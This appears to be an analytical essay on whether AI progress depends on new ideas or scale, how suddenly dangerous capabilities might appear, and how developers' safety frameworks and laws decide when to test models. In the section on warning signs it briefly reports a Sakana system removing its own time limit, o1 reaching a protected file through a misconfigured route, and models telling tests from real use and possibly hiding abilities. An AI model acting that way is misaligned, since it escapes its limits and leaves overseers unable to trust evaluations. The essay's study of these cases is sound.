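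In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The neuroscientist Tony Zador thinks a new type of mathematics was unnecessary. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he says that mathematicians have so far found none in the proof, and that the approach resembles Deep Blue's deep search in chess.

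Zador's own figures point towards the second possibility. He used Claude to sort the steps of five computer-checked proofs into fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof drew on the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any other, and 29 percent of the links between its steps joined different fields. If some of those links are new, the proof would meet Tao's second condition. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that the sorting was automatic. Williams writes that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to judge its ideas yet.

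The proof also followed a weaker result. The Riemann Hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function lie exactly on a line, and mathematicians had long known that they lie less than 1/2 away from it. By October, AI had lowered this bound to 3/8. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that this weaker result already had most of the hypothesis's consequences for number theory. The full proof was a great achievement, but someone following the field closely would have seen it as one of several large steps within a few months.

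Some people discount the proof for a different reason. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight and that this one has not. McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard in *After the heroes* as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, instead compares the proof to Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts in 2016.

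The objection about insight is fair if the aim is to understand prime numbers, but it has little bearing on ability. People had expected the problem to resist AI because they thought it required deep new ideas. Either the system had such ideas, or the problem could be solved without them. Either way, the lack of an idea that people can recognise was a bad guide to what AI could do.

Elliptic curves are the clearest example of progress from more searching. These are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and a curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its infinite families of fractional solutions. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record rose to 29 only in 2024. AI-assisted searches reached 30 and 31 in August 2026, and *Rank ≥ 32* (Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li, 2026) lists a curve with 32 independent points.

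According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, all the new curves came from a technique Elkies introduced in 2006, which finds promising curves by slicing a particular surface. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, estimates that the searchers have examined about 10¹⁹ curves. Li also found several other useful surfaces, so the work involved some refinement as well as computing power.

Mathematicians most want to know whether ranks can grow without limit, and these records don't bring them closer to an answer. Blair Butler, who helped find another rank-32 curve, told Quanta Magazine that answering the question would seem to need "some kind of genuine new idea". Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes saw no hint that any person or computer had one. Discounting the gains from scale is justified here because a search can only produce a finite list of curves, which can't show that ranks have no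 limit.

### Was reasoning training a new idea?

The ARC-AGI scores and most of the mathematical results came after developers began training models to reason in 2024. Whether they count as gains from scale depends largely on how one classifies that training.

Reasoning models are trained with methods that already existed. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto described an important form of reinforcement learning in the 1980s, and DeepMind's AlphaZero used reinforcement learning to master several board games in 2017. Reasoning models also kept the transformer architecture and still get most of their knowledge from pretraining. The publication Transformer describes reasoning training as refining how a model reasons with what it already knows, which makes it look like an extension of existing methods.

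Rewarding models for solving problems with checkable answers was arguably a breakthrough. Developers had mostly trained models to imitate text and to give answers that people liked. The change gave developers a new way to use compute, both in training and when models answer. Chollet saw an ability in o3 that he had not seen in earlier GPT models, and Alexander lists the change as one of six landmarks on the way to current systems.

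Reasoning training is a borderline case of a conceptual breakthrough. It fits the definition reasonably well because it changed what developers trained models to do, but it depended on earlier scaling. Like AlexNet and the transformer, it consisted mostly of existing parts, so anyone who calls those two breakthroughs has little reason to exclude it.

If reasoning models were a conceptual breakthrough, Chollet was right that larger pretrained models alone would make little headway on ARC-AGI. Those who expected language models to keep improving were also right, because the new method built on them instead of replacing them. Sceptics were wrong when they assumed that the next large gains were far off because they required a new idea. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and two years later GPT-6 Astra had nearly perfect scores on a test that Chollet's organisation had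 published in spring 2026.

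## Would dangerous capabilities arrive gradually or suddenly?

A model can improve steadily at every part of a task and still go quickly from almost never finishing the task to usually finishing it. Someone who counts only finished tasks will see a sudden change. This matters most for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a protected network or helping a novice make a biological weapon, because developers and governments need time to put safeguards in place.

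### A task with fifty steps

Suppose a task has 50 steps and a mistake at any step ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p⁵⁰.

| Success per step | Success on all 50 steps | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 98% | 36% | 34 |
| 99% | 60% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

A model whose accuracy per step rises from 90 to 99 percent gains only 9 points on a test of single steps. On a task that requires 50 correct steps in a row, its success rate rises from about 0.5 percent to about 60 percent.

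The last column uses a formula from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Some researchers argue that short tests can make progress seem to slow down while the length of the tasks a model can complete is still growing fast.

The change is less sudden when measured in calendar time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person. Under this model, the agent's 50 percent time horizon is a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Raising the chance of finishing a given task from 1 to 50 percent requires the time horizon to grow 6.6-fold (log₂ 100), or 2.7 doublings. That would take about 19 months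 if horizons double every seven months, as METR first estimated, and about eight months at the 89-day doubling time METR reported in January 2026.

### What the calculation leaves out

The fifty-step calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects a mistake.

Error correction can make a large difference. Suppose a model still gets only 90 percent of steps right, but notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes. Then only 1 percent of steps go wrong for good, as if its error rate had fallen tenfold, and the model completes the task 60 percent of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, reports signs that models are learning to do this. In transcripts of failed attempts, METR's researchers found that models had become much better at adapting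 to mistakes instead of repeating the same unsuccessful action.

Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words appeared one at a time. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best one's accuracy on the whole task fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Larger models kept going longer but had the same weakness. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this weakness, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn.

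The average success per step can also mislead because some tasks are harder than others. If a model gets every step right on half of its 50-step tasks and 80 percent of steps right on the other half, it averages 90 percent per step but completes half the tasks, about a hundred times as many as the formula predicts. A single hard step has the opposite effect, making the formula predict too many successes. A model that does 49 steps perfectly but always fails the remaining one averages 98 percent per step, yet it completes no tasks until it learns that step, and then it completes them all.

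Researchers still disagree about how the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk were constant, a model's 80 percent time horizon would be about a third as long as its 50 percent horizon, but METR found it to be only a sixth to a quarter as long. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as an agent gets further into a task. Zhao argues that success rates for tasks of different lengths can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve even if the risk were constant within each task.

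Zhao also had two reasoning models do the same first steps in a shorter task and in one twice as long. In all four experiments, average accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer task, apparently in large part because its prompt contained longer lists. Testing each step of a dangerous task separately could therefore overstate how well a model would do on the whole task.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

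In 2022 researchers began to describe abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) pointed out that a model's overall loss falls predictably with scale, while its performance on a particular task can jump. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1 percent of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8 percent of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, was right 80 percent of the time. The paper compared predicting performance on a single task to predicting the weather on a single day, which is harder than predicting it for a season.

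*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and it collects dozens of examples. One is Word in Context, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell that a word has different meanings in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given a single example. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested trying a different design. Scale turned out to be enough for Google's PaLM, which later beat chance without the suggested redesign, using about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3.

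Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. The usual score for addition gives no credit unless every digit is right. Suppose that the answer has three digits and that a model gets each one right independently. GPT-3's results then look like this:

| Model size | Whole answer right | Each digit right |
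|---|---|---|
| Under 6 billion parameters | under 1% | under 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The last step increases correct answers tenfold but only slightly more than doubles correct digits. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' answers by how many characters were wrong, the improvement became smooth. They also asked more questions and found that the small models, which had seemed unable to do the sums, got some right. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores.

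Their formula assumes that a model gets each token right independently, which they acknowledge is not true. The all-or-nothing score is also often the one that matters. An accountant can't use a sum with only two of its three digits right, and an attacker whose attack fails at the last step doesn't get the files. The finding gives more reason to hope for a warning than to expect what people can do with a model to change gradually.

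Some jumps remain even with better scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on MMLU and a similar Chinese test. Scores began to rise only once the loss fell below a certain level, even when the researchers measured the probability a model gave to the right answer instead of counting correct answers. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and found that their results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure. Two training runs with the same setup can therefore produce very different results, which makes one small model a poor guide to the next.

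*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes, though in models far smaller than any that could be dangerous. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Scoring clearly explains many of the early examples, but probably not all of them.

### How often did past technologies jump?

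*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, such as the size of ships and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measured jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, that would be 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

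AI Impacts found ten events that each produced a clear jump of more than 100 years' worth of progress in at least one trend. Such jumps appeared in 32 percent of the trends it studied, but it chose trends that seemed likely to have them, so the share among all technologies is probably lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count posted on LessWrong, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author assumes that a stricter review would confirm a third of these, which would reduce the share to 8 percent.

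Some of the ten events depended on a new principle. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT because they released energy from a different source.

Other sudden jumps came from gradual improvement that passed a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that early aeroplanes became faster each year but couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' first plane could reach about 30 miles per hour, close to the speed of the fastest ocean liners of the time. The first nonstop crossing by plane, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the liner record. The record for crossing speed therefore jumped by centuries of progress at the old rate, though no plane had suddenly become much faster.

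Intercontinental missiles followed a similar pattern in 1957. Grace notes that someone who tracked the speed of rockets could have forecast the jump, because a missile has to reach a certain speed to cross an ocean. An AI system could likewise get better at each part of a cyberattack for years before it could complete a whole attack, and measuring its progress on the parts would give some warning.

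The study includes two trends from AI. AlexNet's result on ImageNet was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend, although that trend was based on only two years of contest results. Between 1984 and 2018, the ratings of the best chess programs never jumped ten years ahead of their earlier trend. But ratings can rise smoothly even when what programs can do changes suddenly, as when Deep Blue beat the world champion.

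The rate of progress also changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. She leaves open whether jumps come more often from new insights than from continued work on known methods. Answering that would show whether progress without breakthroughs tends to be smoother.

### Would people recognise a warning?

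Even a visible sign may not lead anyone to act. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, but those who sat with two actors pretending not to care did so only 10 percent of the time. People checked how others were reacting and saw them looking calm.

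Yudkowsky argues that there will never be a fire alarm for general AI, because any sign that it is near is "always going to be arguable". A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but it lets people leave without looking foolish because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo's success at Go more seriously than Deep Blue's at chess because its methods were more general, but others could still dispute what it meant.

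Experts may not see a breakthrough coming either. In 1901, two years before the brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told Orville that powered flight was 50 years away. Yudkowsky also describes a panel of well-known AI researchers who had just agreed that general AI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two answered. Their hesitation suggests that they had not based their view on specific predictions. Both anecdotes are hand-picked, so they can't show how often experts miss what is coming.

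MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes the essay's warning that people who wait will act too late to help much, even in the best case. One reader objected that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them from childhood. If so, AI researchers could choose a warning sign in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and practise responding to it.

### Signs that people explained away

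Seven years later, Scott Alexander observed in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024) that many of the expected signs had already appeared. Conversation and poetry, like chess before them, had stopped counting as signs of intelligence once machines managed them. Alexander thinks the same is happening with signs of danger. Around 2010, an AI that edited its own code to escape a restriction, or hacked its way out of a test environment, would have seemed an obvious warning.

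By 2024, a system that the Japanese company Sakana had built to write scientific papers had removed a time limit from its own code. The system used a programming tool that showed a model an error message and asked for a fix, so removing the limit was an unsurprising response when the program ran out of time. OpenAI had also told its reasoning model o1 to break into a protected file. The testers had accidentally made the file unreachable by setting it up incorrectly, but o1 got its contents through another badly configured part of the system. OpenAI called the behaviour harmless but noted that it showed elements of seeking power to reach a goal.

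Each explanation is convincing by itself, and Alexander does not claim that people were wrong to stay calm. But a similar explanation may be available for a system that really is dangerous. People could test an explanation by treating it as a prediction. If the Sakana system removed its limit only because the tool prompted it for a fix, it should leave the limit alone without that prompt, and the explanation fails if it doesn't.

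Some warnings have led people to act. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, from tests before release, that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The evidence was arguable, much as Yudkowsky had predicted, but the companies acted on it, which weakens the claim that ambiguous signs will always fail to move people. However, the companies still released the models, and adding safeguards is a smaller step than stopping. People can also agree more easily on what counts as help with a weapon than on whether general AI is near.

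### No sign, or a sign that nobody believes

In these cases, people may fail to react because there is no warning sign, or because they see one and dismiss it as more of the same.

Evaluators can miss signs of an emerging capability because they measure it poorly. If a model gets 90 percent of steps right and evaluators run a 50-step task 100 times, there is about a 60 percent chance that they will see no successes. They could conclude that the model lacks the ability, even though a further fall in its error rate would let it succeed most of the time. Giving credit for completed steps would show how close the model is, provided that the evaluators know which steps matter.

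Evaluators may also miss an ability because they never test for it. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a language model accepts any text, so some of its abilities stay unknown until somebody happens to try them. The game AI Dungeon used GPT-3 for fantasy stories, but players found they could get it to discuss any subject.

More detailed tests would not help if a model hid what it could do, because it could do badly on the individual steps as well as on the whole task. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

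Better measurement would do little to stop people from dismissing AI progress, because they already have the evidence and disagree about what it means. They could instead write down in advance which result would change their minds, as Yudkowsky in effect asked the panel to do. Developers' capability thresholds are a formal version of this.

Progress from scale could make developers more likely to miss new dangers and observers more likely to dismiss signs of them. A developer that only enlarges a model has no new method to suggest which new dangers to test for, and observers may assume that a bigger version of a familiar system poses familiar risks. But people can also dismiss a sign of danger when the model does involve a new idea. When o1 got around OpenAI's broken test, people found its behaviour easy to explain away once they knew how it had happened, even though its training was arguably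 a conceptual breakthrough.

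## Do safety-testing rules catch gradual gains?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework of capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company says stronger safeguards must apply. A threshold helps only if somebody checks whether a model has reached it, and thorough checks are slow and expensive. Each company therefore needs a rule for deciding which new models get a full assessment. If the rule requires one only after a large change from the previous model, small gains can add up to any amount of progress without triggering an assessment.

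### Five releases without a large change

Suppose a developer fully assesses one model and then releases five more, each 1.5 times as capable as the last on some measure. The developer's rule requires a new assessment if a model is at least twice as capable as its predecessor. None of the five meets that threshold, but the fifth is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as capable as the assessed model.

The table shows what this could mean for the earlier 50-step task, which fails if the model makes a single mistake. Here "1.5 times as capable" means making two thirds as many mistakes per step. The last column applies a different rule, which requires a new assessment once a model is four times as capable as the last fully assessed model.

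| Model | Capability | Mistakes per step | Success on all 50 steps | New assessment under the fourfold rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed model | 1 | 10% | 0.5% | – |
| Release 1 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 3% | No |
| Release 2 | 2.25 | 4.4% | 10% | No |
| Release 3 | 3.4 | 3.0% | 22% | No |
| Release 4 | 5.1 | 2.0% | 37% | Yes |
| Release 5 | 7.6 | 1.3% | 52% | No |

The fourfold rule catches gradual gains because its baseline stays fixed until the next full assessment. Release 4 triggers an assessment and becomes the new baseline, so release 5 counts as only 1.5 times as capable. But by release 4, the success rate has already risen from 0.5 to 37 percent. A twofold rule with the same kind of baseline would have required assessments at release 2, when the success rate was still 10 percent, and again at release 4.

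### What became of the numerical triggers

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The October 2024 version kept the fourfold figure. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic would "routinely" check whether effective compute had risen more than fourfold, or six months had passed, since the last comprehensive assessment. Both conditions use a fixed baseline, so they would have caught the five releases. One objection in the discussion is that "routinely" sets no deadline, and that firmly promising a full assessment every six months would be better.

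The time effective compute takes to rise fourfold depends on how fast methods improve, which is disputed. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods become 1.6 times as efficient, as the small experiments suggest, effective compute quadruples in eight months. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, it takes just over four months. Two honest assessors could therefore disagree by months about when a model is due for testing.

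In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still had separate preliminary and comprehensive assessments. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced them with Risk Reports, which assess its models' risks together with the safeguards in place. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also separately analyses any model it releases that is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public, but the policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

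The regular reports protect against drift because they cover every publicly deployed model, however small its improvement. The rule for separate analyses is weaker. An analysis in a system card, the document developers publish alongside a new model, counts as a public analysis, so a series of models with brief system cards could keep raising the baseline. The next Risk Report would still be due within six months, but METR's time horizons would roughly quadruple in that time if they kept doubling every 89 days.

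Anthropic measures how fast AI is advancing for one danger, automated AI research. It considers its threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in a year.

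The baseline is the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. This baseline matters because a pace that rises by 20 percent every quarter more than doubles in a year, even though it never doubles from one quarter to the next. In October, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, but its range of 1.3 to 3 times leaves open whether the pace had doubled.

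OpenAI's first framework, a beta version published in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023), called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough, so scaling alone could trigger a test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped both triggers and instead covers new or updated deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. Because that rule compares a model with the threshold rather than with its predecessor, a series of small gains can't in principle avoid testing under it. In practice, somebody has to judge what is plausible each time. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that the new framework hardly discusses the evaluations themselves.

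In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It removed those numbers in February 2025 but kept an alert level meant to warn that a model might reach a threshold before the next round of tests.

There are good reasons to give up a trigger based on compute. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including giving it more compute when it answers. Anthropic also says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

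But words such as "significantly" and "plausible" leave more room for misjudging gradual gains. An assessor who sees a new model as just a larger version of the old one may decide that it needs no new analysis, whereas a fourfold rule applies whatever the assessor thinks. No published case shows a company skipping an assessment for this reason, though such a decision would seldom become public.

### Lines drawn by law

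The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and includes compute from later fine-tuning. Developers can't avoid these thresholds by increasing compute in small steps, because each law compares every model with the same number. Grok 4, trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is above both.

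The weakness of a compute threshold is that it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. If methods become three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model without reaching California's threshold. The thresholds also mainly determine which models and companies the law covers, so a developer already far above them needs another rule for when to test again.

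The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses repeated testing more directly. A company that signs the code can test a model more lightly if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the code came out. The new model's scores on relevant quick benchmarks must also not exceed the reference model's by more than a negligible margin of error.

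Each of the five hypothetical releases would fail that condition if the benchmarks measured the ability in question. A saturated benchmark would not reveal the difference. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company follows the code, alongside its own Preparedness Framework.

### Models that reached a threshold

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons. Because the model's relevant knowledge and skills had steadily improved, Anthropic could no longer rule out that it had crossed the threshold for requiring these safeguards, as it had for every earlier model. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed it. The safeguards included filters on dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model's weights, the parameters needed to run a copy.

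OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company treated the system as having High capability in biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. People in the 2025 forecasting survey had given this rise in OpenAI's risk rating only a 30 percent chance.

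In a later, more serious case, OpenAI determined on August 7, 2026, that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, whereas High capability could amplify existing ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

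After that finding and a separate security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and put its largest planned run on hold. It also extended automatic monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, which it estimates uses about 20 percent as much compute as the activity being monitored. OpenAI said it would revise its framework too. After the 2025 revision, AI Lab Watch had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. The threshold did prompt action, but OpenAI was still building some of the safeguards when it had to apply them.

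None of these cases clearly depended on a new idea. Claude Opus 4 used reasoning training, which developers had already adopted, and ChatGPT agent mainly combined abilities from earlier OpenAI products. Astra is harder to judge because OpenAI has disclosed little about how it made the model. Although neither of the first two advances involved a breakthrough, the companies acted because they could no longer show that the accumulated gains were harmless.

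That is encouraging, but the cases are a biased sample, because they leave out any model that reached a threshold without its developer noticing.

### A limit based on prediction

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a continuous measure that could supplement thresholds. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

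log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

Log-perplexity is another name for the loss in the scaling laws, and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki proposed shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expected new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be and warned that "we may not be testing for them today". On November 30, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI called in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI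 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up.

Testing models on held-out text is an appealing way to catch gradual gains. Developers can keep using the same text, so the baseline stays fixed and small improvements still register, whether they come from a larger model, cleaner data or a new architecture.

Regular testing can miss a gradual gain if models improve quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's published results for 13 models on held-out material from its own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the earlier pace, a model would take eleven months to pass through Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent pace it would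 take under seven weeks, so a developer that assessed its models every three months could miss the window.

The acceleration may be partly an artefact of measurement. In his blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

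A larger problem, according to the post, is that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after the initial stage. A trigger based on perplexity alone would have caught GPT-4.5, a clear case of scale, and could have missed the reasoning models, which arguably involved a new idea. People who worry that scale is neglected expect the opposite error.

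### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a combined capability index and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 to 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

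Kaplan also argued that a developer could avoid the limit, while giving up almost nothing, by making its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example. A model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, yet could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

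Kaplan's remaining objection is that limiting initial training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. He suggested also tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica agrees in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that the share of AI development done by AI, and people's ability to monitor it, deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

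Comparing companies would be difficult too. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one quarter. One treats the word as a single token, so its log-perplexity is 1.39. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, so its log-perplexity is 0.69, though it predicted the word no better. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove that difference.

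Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. With perplexity held fixed, newer models still improved about half as fast as the best of these models did overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held at the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Companies might also put more effort into reinforcement learning once they could no longer improve the initial training.

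Larsen and colleagues, who are more worried than most about rapid progress, support the proposal anyway. They think existing models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better methods that the limit stopped them from using, which could cause a sudden jump if the limit ended. But they expect an incomplete standard would still provide more time, and that companies could add to it.

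Perplexity is inadequate as the only limit but looks useful as one of several triggers. A fall in perplexity could prompt a full assessment even when a model has passed every test for known dangers. A reasoning model that improved without a fall in perplexity would need a separate trigger based on the finished model's abilities.

### Models that outsiders can't test

All these rules apply to models that the public may not have seen. OpenAI's chart, for example, includes an internal model with a lower perplexity than GPT-6.2. Someone who judges progress from released models sees an earlier stage of it. If outsiders test a model six months after its developer does, at the recent pace the developer's newest model will already have a time horizon about four times as long.

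Public reports close only part of that gap. OpenAI announced its finding about Astra before the model's release, eleven days after making the finding. Anthropic's policy gives it 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that an internal model could pose certain risks significantly beyond those of the models already analysed. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that judgement, not when the model gains the ability. Outside reviewers can see more than the public does, but Anthropic requires a full external review only when a Risk Report both covers a model past the threshold for automated research and leaves out important information.

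*Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. This gives its staff time to examine the model, but the policy allows 30 days for publishing an analysis, so a new model could begin helping to build its successor before anyone outside the company learns of the danger.
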